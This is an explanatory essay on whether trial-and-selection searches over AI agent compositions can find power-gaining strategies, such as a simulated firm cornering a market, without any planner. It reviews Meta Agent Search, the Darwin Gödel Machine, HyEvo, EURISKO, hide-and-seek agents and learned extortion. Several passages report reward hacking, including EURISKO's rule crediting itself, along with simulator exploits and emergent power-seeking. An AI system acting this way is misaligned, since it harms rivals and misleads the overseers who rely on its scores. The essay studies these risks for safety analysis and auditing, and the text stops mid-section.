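# Can trial-and-selection over combinations of AI agents discover new strategies for gaining power?

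## What is being searched, and what is in dispute?

In automated agent design, a branch of artificial intelligence research, a computer program rather than an engineer works out how a group of AI agents should divide up a task. The program generates many candidate arrangements, tests each one, keeps the best and builds new candidates from them. Natural selection works in a similar way, and it produced wings and eyes without anyone planning them. This raises a safety concern, because such a search might find a new way of gaining power, for instance over a market, even though no part of the system had planned to gain any. Whether this can happen is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what counts as a part that plans.

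### Agents, compositions and the search loop

An agent here is a language model with instructions, and often with tools and a memory, that carries out a task over several steps. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition, and its own definition includes planning among the things agents do. A planner is a component that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses among them before acting. Small local plans are very common in systems of agents. For example, an agent that buys goods for a firm may plan its purchases. So the claim that a system gained power without a planner has to mean that no component planned the gain in power.

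An agent composition is a particular arrangement of agents: which roles exist, what instructions each role gets, who passes what to whom, and which tools and rules they share. *Inherit-MAS* (2026) represents one as a directed graph, with an agent or a processing step at each node and the intermediate results travelling along the edges. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write it as

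Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ})

where Γ is the architecture that connects the nodes, ψᵢ is the language model at node i, Cᵢ is its context (the prompt and the memory) and Wᵢ is its set of tools. A search can vary any of these. *EvoMAS* (2026), for example, edits roles, models, prompts, tool access and communication links. The score, in *Inherit-MAS*, belongs to the final answer or to the state in which the work leaves the environment. It is a score for the whole composition, and no agent gets a mark of its own.

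A generate-and-test search over compositions has a generator, an evaluator and an archive. The generator writes new candidates. In current systems it is usually a language model, though it could be a random-number routine. The evaluator determines which candidates to keep, and it may be a formula, a simulation that produces a number, another language model acting as judge, a person or a market. The archive holds earlier candidates with their scores. In each cycle, the generator alters a candidate from the archive, the altered composition runs for a set time, the evaluator scores the outcome, and the composition and its score go into the archive for the next cycle. *Organon* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, divides the same cycle into four procedures that pick parents, vary them, evaluate the results and determine which survive. The evaluator as defined here covers the last two,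 since whether a candidate is kept depends on the survival rule as well as the score.

The objective is the result that counts as success for the whole system, as distinct from any one agent's local task. The evaluation horizon is how long a candidate runs before it is scored.

### A simulated trading firm

Consider, as an example, a hypothetical trading firm in a simulation. It buys an industrial chemical from a dozen suppliers and sells it to factories, in competition with a few simulated rivals. Eight agents run the firm, one in each role, and each role has a menu of sixteen policies, each a sentence or two of instruction. The models, tools and lines of communication stay fixed, so in the notation above only the prompts inside the Cᵢ change. A candidate is a choice of one policy per role. The firm trades under those policies for a simulated year, and the candidate's score is the firm's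 cash on the last day.

| Role | One of its sixteen policies |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimate demand from last year's orders |
| Purchasing | Buy early, before the busy season |
| Contracts | Guarantee suppliers a volume in return for exclusive supply |
| Pricing | Match rivals' prices, up or down |
| Sales | Serve long-standing customers first |
| Storage | Hold stock until an order arrives |
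| Credit | Borrow against stock and repay as it sells |
| Compliance | Check each contract against a list of banned terms |

Sixteen options for each of eight roles give 16⁸ = 4,294,967,296 possible compositions. At one second per simulated year, trying them all would take about 136 years, so the search can only try a sample. The menus contain 8 × 16 = 128 policies, which a careful person could read in an afternoon without finding anything alarming.

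Suppose the composition in the table runs. In spring, while the chemical is cheap, the purchasing agent fills the warehouse. The contracts agent offers to buy a guaranteed volume from every supplier that agrees to sell to nobody else, and most accept. Rivals sell from the stock they have, but they cannot win customers by cutting prices, because the pricing agent matches each cut. When they try to restock in autumn, hardly any suppliers are free to sell to them, so they raise their prices to ration what is left. The pricing agent matches the rise, as its policy requires, and the firm sells its stockpile at prices that its own contracts have driven up.

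The firm has cornered the market. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, defines a corner as enough relative control of a commodity to control its price. No policy in the table mentions cornering the market, and none would achieve it alone. Rivals could restock if the firm bought early without also having the contracts. With the contracts but no full warehouse, the firm would be short of goods when prices peak. Price matching doesn't affect supply.

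Exclusive contracts are the most suspicious of the three policies, but even they look ordinary. The FTC, which enforces US competition law, regards them as generally lawful. It sees more potential for harm when the contracts run longer, cover more suppliers and leave fewer alternatives. Most of these factors depend on the market and can't be judged from the policy alone. In one FTC case, a drug maker held ten-year exclusive agreements for an essential ingredient and was then able to raise the price of its medicine by more than 3,000 percent. The FTC found that the company had used the agreements to keep other drug makers out, a purpose that nobody in the simulated firm has.

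### Power, novelty and representation

A power-relevant strategy is a course of action that increases control over resources, markets, rules or other actors, whether or not anyone intends it to. Other definitions depend on the agent's aim. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which classifies the behaviour of simulated agents, counts actions as power-seeking if they are "primarily aimed at increasing an agent's control, influence, or surplus resources" beyond short-term survival. That definition would exclude the corner, since no agent aims at it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is closer to the first definition. In its example, an AI system running a company's supply chain seeks power because doing so works, and need not want power as a person might.

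The wider sense is harder to apply, because control is hard to measure without knowing what it is for. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), argues that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without information about its final goals. He also distinguishes seeking power for oneself from trying to disempower others. Cornering a market is an easy case on both counts: almost anyone would call it a gain in power, and the firm's control of the supply deprives its rivals of that control. Subtler cases, such as a firm keeping more cash in reserve, will be harder to classify.

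Power-relevant strategies also need to be distinguished from reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A credit policy that took out an enormous loan on the last day of the year would raise the firm's cash without earning anything. That would be reward hacking, but it would give the firm no more power over anyone. The corner does earn money in the simulation, and whether it defeats the purpose of the score depends on what the owners wanted to use the score for.

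Here, a strategy is novel if neither the designers nor any component of the system had described it before the search produced it. Corners are centuries old, so the example is novel only relative to the system. It easily meets this condition if the generator draws policies at random. If the generator is a language model, its training data very probably described corners, so more evidence is needed to show that the idea came from the search rather than the training data.

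A system can also use a strategy without representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program amounted to that thought. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) considers three ways such a remark could be true. The program might construct the goal of moving the queen while it runs, for instance from a general rule about deploying its highest-rated piece, in which case it does represent the goal. It might execute an instruction to move the queen early without having any representation of that instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Or it might contain only poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until a queen move is the only way left to protect the knights. In this last case,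 the early queen move results from the tactics and the opponents' replies together, and neither the programmer nor the machine has it as a goal.

The corner could be like that, with suppliers and rivals in place of the chess opponents. But for Cummins, what counts is the representations that exist in the system as it runs, so the program text alone can't settle whether a strategy is represented. The same condition applies here. If the purchasing agent writes to the contracts agent in October that the firm now holds most of the supply and should keep it, then the running firm represents the strategy, even if none of the 128 policies does. Anyone who claims that a strategy was represented nowhere needs to have checked the agents' messages and whatever the generator wrote while composing candidates.

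### Two views of the search

According to what may be called the selection view, a search can find a strategy like the corner without a planner. The argument has four premises: some compositions corner the market; they end the year with more cash than the rest; the search tries enough candidates to find one; and it keeps whichever has the most cash. None of these requires a component that predicts the corner or prefers it. If the other five roles make no difference, one composition in 16³ = 4,096 contains the three policies that matter, and 10,000 random draws would include at least one such composition about 91 percent of the time. Redwood Research states a similar principle for single models, that training should be expected to produce patterns of thought whose behaviour gets those same patterns selected. The selection view extends this principle from patterns inside one model to arrangements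 of several. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes Dennett's remark that "There is no Gaudí in the termite castle", which refers to a termite mound that looks like Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona but was built without a planner.

This differs from the usual account of how AI systems would come to seek power. In that account, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes it, agents with many different goals will be motivated to seek power because power helps with most goals. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists what the central case requires. The AI must make plans, act on them, carry them through, and understand the world well enough to consider taking power. It must also care about outcomes over a long enough time and find the attempt worthwhile on balance. An inspector could check each of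 the firm's eight agents against this list and find that none meets all the conditions. On the selection view, the firm would corner the market anyway, so checking each agent for power-seeking is not enough.

The opposing position, the hidden-planner view, is that the evaluator or the generator is in fact the planner. The simulation predicts how suppliers, rivals and prices would respond to a composition before any real firm has adopted it, and the evaluator then compares the outcomes and keeps the best. This fits the definition of a planner given above, because the system predicts the results of possible actions and chooses among them before acting, even though the parts that do this are outside the firm. Carlsmith allows for this kind of redescription when he says that his discussion still applies to an agent built out of modular parts, taken as a whole.

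The generator may also be doing more than shuffling. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* describes plain selection, in which a process makes a candidate, gets feedback on it and tries again, but he adds that a powerful search tends to be somewhat clever about what it tries next. It can build a model of how scores vary across the candidates and search that model to plan its next trial. A language model that reads the archive, notices that early buying and exclusive contracts do well together, and proposes adding price matching has understood a good part of the corner. If either component is a planner, there is always something to inspect, and talk of power without a planner overlooks that component.

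Part of this dispute is about words. Both views can accept that the evaluator represents the objective, since somebody wrote down that cash on the last day is what counts. Both can also accept that a simulation predicts things, and that a search run directly in a live market would not have predicted anything in advance. They disagree about how much the evaluator must contain. An evaluator that only reads a bank balance represents the goal but no way of reaching it. The hidden-planner view is strongest if the loop needs a component that models the whole objective, including the routes to it, and weakest if a single number is enough. This view also combines two claims, that there is a component to inspect and that inspecting it would reveal the corner. The first could be true and the second false, since someone who inspected the firm's evaluator would find one line of code that returns a cash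 figure.

### What depends on the answer

Companies have begun to use teams of agents for business planning and software, but most safety research considers only individual models, according to Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They define an AI organisation as a group of agents in different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal, a definition that fits the trading firm. They conclude that safety results for single agents do not establish that a system of many agents is safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also holds that well-behaved individuals do not guarantee a well-behaved group. It concedes, however, that none of the studies it draws on had established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so a critic could reply that the individual agents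 were at fault.

A search makes the problem worse because it keeps changing the arrangement of agents in response to a score. If the selection view is right, an owner who buys eight agents with clean safety records and lets a search choose their policies has learned very little about the resulting firm. The owner would have to run the winning composition and measure things other than cash, such as the share of suppliers under exclusive contract or the number of rivals still able to buy. The owner would also have to repeat this test after each change, since a new policy in one role can be enough to corner a market that the other seven agents had only partly cornered.

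If the hidden-planner view is right, auditing is much easier, because an auditor could examine one evaluator and one generator. An identifiable person would also be responsible for having written or approved them. The danger is trusting that audit when the evaluator contains only the cash figure.

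## How does a search over combinations of agents work?

An auditor would find different things inside a search depending on how its builders set it up. Hu and colleagues divide the set-up into three choices. The search space is the set of systems the search can express. The search algorithm, which includes the generator and the archive, is the procedure for exploring this space. The evaluation function produces the score, which may measure accuracy, cost, speed or safety. For the trading firm, the search space is the set of possible policy choices, and the evaluation function is the cash figure.

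A search can only find designs that are in its search space. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, changes only the wording of prompts, so it can never produce an agent with a different workflow. Hu and colleagues let their search write Python code instead. Python can express any computation, so in principle this space contains every possible combination of prompts, tools and workflows. They see a safety benefit in using code, because people can read each design that the search produces. But the whole space is too large to read through beforehand, unlike the trading firm's 128 policies.

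### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues tried out the idea by building a system called Meta Agent Search. Its generator is a language model called the meta agent. They give it a framework of fewer than 100 lines of code, with basic functions for querying a model and formatting prompts, so the meta agent only has to write one function, which takes in a task and returns an answer. That function can call a model many times, give each call a different role and pass the output of one call to another, so it can define a whole composition of agents.

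A run goes as follows:

1. The researchers seed the archive with known designs and their scores. One is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Another is Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new design in words and then writes it as code.
3. It reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with those in the archive, replaces it if it isn't new enough and looks for mistakes. In the second it checks the code against a list of common errors.
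4. The new design runs on a set of validation tasks with known answers. If the code crashes, the meta agent reads the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
5. The design goes into the archive with its score, and the next cycle begins at step 2.

This loop never removes a design from the archive because of a low score. Scores affect the search only because the meta agent reads them before writing the next design. The meta agent also receives a description of the benchmark, instructions to maximise the performance metric by proposing "interestingly new agents", and encouragement to take ideas from academic papers. A generator that drew the trading firm's policies at random would have none of this information.

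### How one run combined its ideas

Hu and colleagues describe in detail one run on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. They used only puzzles with grids of at most five by five cells, 20 for validation and 60 for the final test. GPT-4 was the meta agent, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran the designs. The search lasted 25 iterations and cost about $500. The evaluator measured how often the output grid exactly matched the correct one over five passes through the set.

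The design from iteration 3 made several attempts at a puzzle, refined them and combined the best, and the meta agent reused this pattern in many later designs. Three other ideas first appeared in separate designs, none of which scored highly. The design in iteration 5 collected feedback from varied sources. In iteration 11, the meta agent added expert roles that judged an answer for particular traits, such as efficiency or simplicity. In iteration 12, it added a model call that imitated human feedback.

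The best design of the run uses all of them. It first writes five candidate programs for the hidden rule and drops any that fail on every example. One model call comments on each surviving program as a human reviewer might, and three others comment as experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity. It then revises each program three times based on the comments. Finally, it ranks the programs by how many examples they solve and passes the top three to a last model call, which writes the answer.

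Hu and colleagues call such earlier ideas stepping stones, a term from research on open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new and usable things rather than reach one fixed target. A stepping stone is useful because later candidates build on it, whatever its own score. A search that kept only its best design so far would probably have lost all three ideas before it could combine them. The parts of a strategy like the corner earn little on their own, so a search that keeps weak candidates has more chances to bring those parts together.

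The gain in this run was small. The best design from the search solved 13.7 percent of the 60 test puzzles (about eight), and the best hand-made design solved 8.0 percent (about five). The margins of error overlap. Hu and colleagues also picked their top designs by accuracy on the test puzzles, so some of the lead may be luck. The gains were clearer in other subjects, each tested on 800 questions. In mathematics, the search found a design that got 53.4 percent right, against 39.0 percent for the best hand-made one. In reading comprehension, the search found a design that scored 79.4, against 65.8 for the best hand-made one, on the F1 score, which measures how closely an answer overlaps with the correct one.

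A composition's performance also depends on the model that runs it. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Claude Sonnet, the winning ARC design scored 38.7 percent, slightly below plain Self-Refine at 39.3 percent. Another design from the same search, with simpler feedback and more refinement, scored 48.3 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needed the winning design's elaborate feedback because it was bad at judging its own answers.

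The designs used to seed the archive also affect the results. Hu and colleagues repeated the search with an empty archive and still beat the hand-made designs in all four question-answering domains they tried. Results were somewhat worse than with seeds in three domains, but accuracy in mathematics rose from 53.4 to 67.5 percent. They suspect that the known designs had narrowed the meta agent's exploration. Even with an empty archive, though, the generator, GPT-4, had already learned about many of these techniques in training.

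In all these domains, the evaluator measured accuracy or F1 on validation questions, with 32 questions in science and 128 in each of the others. Every question was a single-step task with a known answer. The meta agent received the score but no record of how a design had failed. Hu and colleagues list this among the things to improve.

### Agents that edit their own code

The meta agent in Meta Agent Search designs other agents and never changes itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which each agent rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark.

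The search begins with a single coding agent, a language model with a command-line tool and a simple file editor. The model stays fixed, but the code around it, which contains the prompts, tools and workflow, can change. The workflow can grow to include several model calls with different jobs. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at modifying itself, since modifying itself is a programming task.

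In each cycle, the search picks a parent from the archive. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and the official tests for that task, then proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child. The child attempts a set of benchmark tasks and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low. About half of the children in the main experiment met this condition.

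The search picks parents at random, but with unequal chances. If an agent has solved a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those that have had few children. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 percent but has no children yet gets about 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. No agent's chance ever falls to zero, unless it solves every task, in which case the search leaves it out.

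The agents can't edit this rule or the procedure that maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave such edits for future work. So although the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself, an ordinary fixed program determines which modifications have descendants, and an auditor could read that program.

Its evaluator measures the share of programming tasks an agent completes, judged by tests the agent can't see while it works. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which has real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. To save money, they tested in stages. Each agent first tried ten tasks. Those that did well enough tried 50 more, and the strongest on SWE-bench went on to a total of 200. The results after 80 iterations were as follows, with Polyglot figures from a subset of 50 tasks.

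| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, almost all of the gain disappears. When the search keeps only the latest agent, a harmful change damages the only agent available to make the next one. Weaker candidates seem to contribute something, since always choosing the top scorer from the archive loses about a third of the gain on both benchmarks, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Self-modification also helps. When the starting agent made all the changes, as the fixed meta agent does in Meta Agent Search,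 progress was quick at first and then tapered off.

Part of the apparent gain on Polyglot was specific to the 50 tasks used in the search. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of those tasks but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly changed (14.2 percent on the full benchmark). Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the gaps in the table, since Zhang and colleagues ran the full search three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The full search on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, roughly twice as much as the version without an archive or the one without self-modification. None of the versions simply drew unrelated candidates from the model, so the table doesn't show whether an archive beats plain sampling.

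The improvements were ordinary software engineering. The new file editor could show and replace particular lines instead of whole files. The new workflow made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose the best one. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of tasks, against 19.0 percent for the starting agent with the same model. Unlike the winning ARC design, these changes still helped with a stronger model.

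### Writing the parts as well as the arrangement

Searching through free-form code can be inefficient, so many later systems narrowed the space by giving the generator a library of ready-made parts. The generator could choose parts, connect them and adjust their settings, but people still had to write the library. *HyEvo* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) removes the library. Its generator writes each node of the workflow itself, either as a call to a language model or as ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. The search can therefore vary what each node does, whether it uses a model, how the nodes connect and under what conditions work passes from one to the next.

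This is new in comparison with searches that use a library. Meta Agent Search could in principle do all of it already, since its designs were Python programs, and the winning ARC design used plain code to filter and rank its attempts. What HyEvo adds is to treat code as a separate kind of node and to give the search a reason to use it. Its score is an average over questions of

R = 0.9 S + 0.05 / (1 + 5C) + 0.05 / (1 + T/60)

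where S measures whether the answer is right, C is the cost of producing it and T is the time it takes. With T in seconds, cutting a one-minute workflow to almost nothing adds 0.025 to the score, as much as 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Code nodes are cheap and fast, so they raise the last two terms. Correctness still makes up nine-tenths of the maximum score, and for HyEvo it means right answers to mathematics problems or programs that pass their tests.

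HyEvo's archive is more elaborate than the other two. It has two populations, called islands, and each island sorts its workflows into a grid by how many nodes they have and what proportion of those nodes are model calls. Each cell keeps only its best workflow, so a simple workflow with a mediocre score can survive if it is the best of its type. Each island also keeps a full history of its valid workflows, and about half of all parents come from these histories rather than from the grids. Every 15 iterations, HyEvo copies the best workflows from one island to the other.

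To produce a candidate, the generator reads a parent workflow and its error logs, the best workflow on the island, and a workflow from a different cell. It writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and then a new workflow. Each candidate runs on half of the validation questions, and only candidates that score above a threshold run on the other half.

In a run on mathematics problems, one island developed a workflow that used code to check the format of the model's answer. The other developed a workflow that analysed the problem and solved it in separate steps. After the second workflow was copied to the first island, the generator combined the two. The combined workflow analyses the problem, solves it, checks the format with code and asks a model for a correction only if the check fails. As in the ARC run, one design combined parts that had developed separately, but here the islands were designed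 to keep them apart, and the generator had the failure logs to work from.

Xu and colleagues report that HyEvo, using GPT-4o mini, averaged 84.8 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 82.3 percent for AFlow, a leading search that uses a library, and 77.5 percent for a single plain model call. On one set of programming problems, HyEvo's workflow cost about a thirteenth as much to run as AFlow's and took a tenth of the time.

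The evidence that HyEvo's archive helps is much weaker than for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a test on mathematics problems, the full system scored 80.67 percent on the validation set, the version without the grid scored 78.99 percent, and the version in which the generator wrote no diagnosis scored 76.47 percent. These percentages match 96, 94 and 91 correct answers out of 119. If those are the counts, the full system answered only two more questions correctly than the version without the grid.

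In the same comparison, Meta Agent Search averages 75.1 percent and scores below the single model call on all five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues took this figure from the paper that introduced MaAS, a competing method, so it isn't a neutral replication. Still, it conflicts with the gains that Hu and colleagues found with other models and benchmarks. This kind of search doesn't reliably find a composition that does better than a single model call.

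### What current searches select for

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of self-improving agents, which it describes as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. It distinguishes methods that update the language model from methods that update its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Meta Agent Search, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyEvo all change only the scaffold, which is typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining a model.

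According to Ren and colleagues, the feedback available differs greatly between fields. In software, results are clear because a program passes or fails its tests, and mistakes are usually reversible. Agents that use websites get little feedback on whether they completed a task, and a change in page layout can quickly undo an improvement. In science, evaluation is expensive and noisy, and an apparent advance may come from exploiting a weak measure of success. This helps explain why so much of the work relies on benchmarks with known answers. A search needs to score many candidates, and few real-world outcomes are practical to measure that often.

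EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The user therefore did much of the evaluator's job. Ren and colleagues think the need for a reliable automatic evaluator remains a problem in modern systems.

Scoring candidates by benchmark accuracy also limits what these experiments can show about power. A mathematics problem has no suppliers to sign up or rivals to shut out, and a candidate that solves it has no more control over anything when it starts the next one. Cornering a market could not have raised a score in any of the three systems. They produced better file editors and feedback loops, but that is very weak evidence about what the same kind of search would produce if the score were a firm's cash.

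Games are closer to the trading firm because they have opponents and the score depends on beating them. Ren and colleagues warn that agents trained in games may learn to exploit a simulator or a narrow range of opponents, then fail when the rules or opponents change. They add that a score based only on winning and losing cannot govern persuasion or deception. A search over trading firms would face both problems. The way it found to corner the market might work only because the simulated suppliers sign exclusive contracts too readily. If it also worked on real suppliers, the cash score would not penalize it.

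## Have such searches found strategies that nobody put in?

Researchers have searched for strategies in games and simulated societies since the early 1980s, and several of the results surprised them. Their surprise alone is weak evidence that a strategy was new, because novelty depends on the observer, as it does in formal definitions of open-endedness. So for each result it matters whether the designers or anyone else already knew the strategy, and whether it was in the generator's training data.

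### EURISKO's fleets

The best-known early case is EURISKO, the program that could modify its own problem-solving rules. Its inventor, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used it to enter a national tournament of the war game Traveller in July 1981. Each player designed a fleet of up to about 100 ships on an imaginary budget of one trillion credits. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), each ship involved about fifty factors, such as how thick its armour was and how much fuel it carried.

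Lenat gave EURISKO descriptions of 146 concepts. The ones Johnson lists include Acceleration, Damage and Meson Gun, and none of those is a plan for a whole fleet. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and altered the designs after each result. It also rated the worth of each concept, up to 1,000. Energy Gun, for example, started at 500 and fell to 100 after battles showed how easily armour stopped it.

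After about 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of the human players used around twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In its first tournament battle, EURISKO's fleet lost fifty ships but destroyed nineteen of the opponent's twenty. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. That idea came from an accident in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat stayed afloat round after round while the rest of its fleet sank.

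Lenat wrote that the changes to the fleets were random at first. The program then picked up patterns, such as fleets doing better with more armour and smaller ships, and turned them into rules for designing later fleets. So EURISKO came to represent its own strategy, but only after fleets using it had done better in battle.

The search also produced a rule that Lenat didn't want. During one run, the rule's worth kept rising, although it did nothing useful. It looked for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator, which earned it credit for them. This is reward hacking, and nothing in Johnson's account suggests that anyone had described the trick beforehand.

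People dispute how much of the tournament win to credit to the program. Lenat removed bad rules by hand, and when he read each night's results, he encouraged the conjectures that looked fruitful. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent, but said the program had come up with all the innovative designs. He also told Johnson that he had never played Traveller before the tournament, which makes it less likely that he designed the winning fleet himself, though he could still have steered the search towards it. Outsiders could do little to check, because neither the code nor the technical specifications came out until Lenat's death in 2023, according to the encyclopaedia page on EURISKO kept by the online forum LessWrong.

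Contributors to an online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, raise two doubts about the win but report no attempt to test them. One thinks that even 40 percent is probably too much credit for the program, because Lenat was trying to promote it. Another suspects that the win had more to do with Traveller than with EURISKO, because the make-up of the two fleets largely decided each battle, so any program that simulated enough battles could have found a winning fleet. If Lenat did most of the steering, the case is weak evidence for the selection view. But if simulation alone would have been enough, the case is better evidence than it first appears, because the search needed even less intelligence to succeed.

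The 1982 tournament is a partial check on whether EURISKO had found more than one lucky trick. EURISKO won again, although the organisers had changed the rules and announced the final version only about a week beforehand. Lenat told Johnson that its rules of thumb were general enough to carry over. The organisers then said that they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983. Spinward Flow, a member of a forum for Traveller players, quotes another player's understanding that the 1982 fleet had fast, unarmoured ships and was nearly the opposite of the first. If so, EURISKO did not simply repeat its earlier strategy. But Pete, another player trying to reconstruct the tournaments, had a listing of the 1981 fleet and was still asking whether one existed for 1982.

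### Strategies learned from reward alone

Reinforcement learning also works by trial and error, but it repeatedly adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network instead of keeping some candidates and throwing out others. These adjustments make actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Two experiments from before the current wave of language-model agents show how much a system can learn from a reward alone.

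In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching objects. The networks started with random weights and had no language or training data in which anyone could have described a strategy.

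The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place beforehand. Then the seekers began climbing a ramp onto a box and riding the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. In the end the hiders locked all the boxes too. OpenAI said it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

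People already used barricades. Box riding was new to the designers, but it depended on a quirk of the simulator, much as a firm's strategy might depend on a loophole in a regulation. New strategies kept appearing because each side's success changed the problem for the other. The rivals in the simulated trading firm's market don't learn, so a search there would lack that pressure to find new strategies.

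The other experiment produced a strategy for controlling an opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With common payoffs, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player can enforce the relation

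s₁ − 1 = χ (s₂ − 1)

where s₁ is the extortioner's average payoff, s₂ is the victim's and χ is a number greater than 1 that the extortioner chooses. The extortioner only has to remember the previous round. For χ = 3, it cooperates with the following probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
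| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A victim that always cooperates averages 21/11, or about 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Each would get 3 if both always cooperated. But the victim can't raise its own average by defecting against this strategy, so a victim that only tries to raise its own score will cooperate.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), by Chris Lu and colleagues, describes a method, M-FOS, that learned to extort. It treats each repeated game as a single move in a longer game. After each repeated game, M-FOS selects its next strategy based on the strategies both players just used, while the opponent goes on learning. The search varies the rule for making that selection and scores each rule by M-FOS's total payoff over the whole series. Earlier methods of influencing a learning opponent needed access to the opponent's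 learning rule to calculate how it would respond, but M-FOS does not. As far as Lu and colleagues knew, it was the first method to learn this kind of extortion.

Extortion isn't novel by the definition used here, because Press and Dyson had published it ten years earlier and Lu and colleagues knew of it. But nobody had put it into the system, so its origin is clearer than that of many apparently newer discoveries. It is also relevant to power, because the extortioner controls how much the victim can gain.

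The result depended on scoring play over many games. In a single round, defecting scores higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Extortion works because the victim learns over many games to give in, so a score for one round would have missed its value. The result also depended on the opponent. When M-FOS players trained against each other, they ended up cooperating.

Both experiments show that optimizing a score can produce a strategy that the score doesn't describe. They don't show that variation and selection would find the same strategy in a practical number of trials. Reinforcement learning learns more from each trial because it can assign credit to individual actions. In hide-and-seek, the training also used networks that estimated future reward from the full state of the game, including objects that the agents couldn't see. These networks weren't planners, because they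 didn't compare courses of action, but estimating future reward is part of planning. Even with this help, the agents needed more than a hundred million games to learn to defend against ramps, whereas Meta Agent Search ran for 25 iterations on its ARC puzzles. A search over trading firms would receive only each firm's final cash total, with no indication of which contract had earned the money.

Reinforcement learning has also found strategies that were new to people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who worked on the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. He recalls that AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of patterns unknown to human players, who now study them. But AlphaGo Zero plans by looking ahead through possible continuations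 before choosing a move, so its results can't show what a search achieves without a planner.

### Discovery or recall?

When a language model writes the candidates, a search can work with far fewer trials, but it becomes harder to tell whether the model discovered a strategy or recalled it from its training data. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, tried to separate the two in a game of tag on an unbounded plane. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn freely. GPT-4o wrote the policies for both sides as Python code, starting from one simple human-written policy for each.

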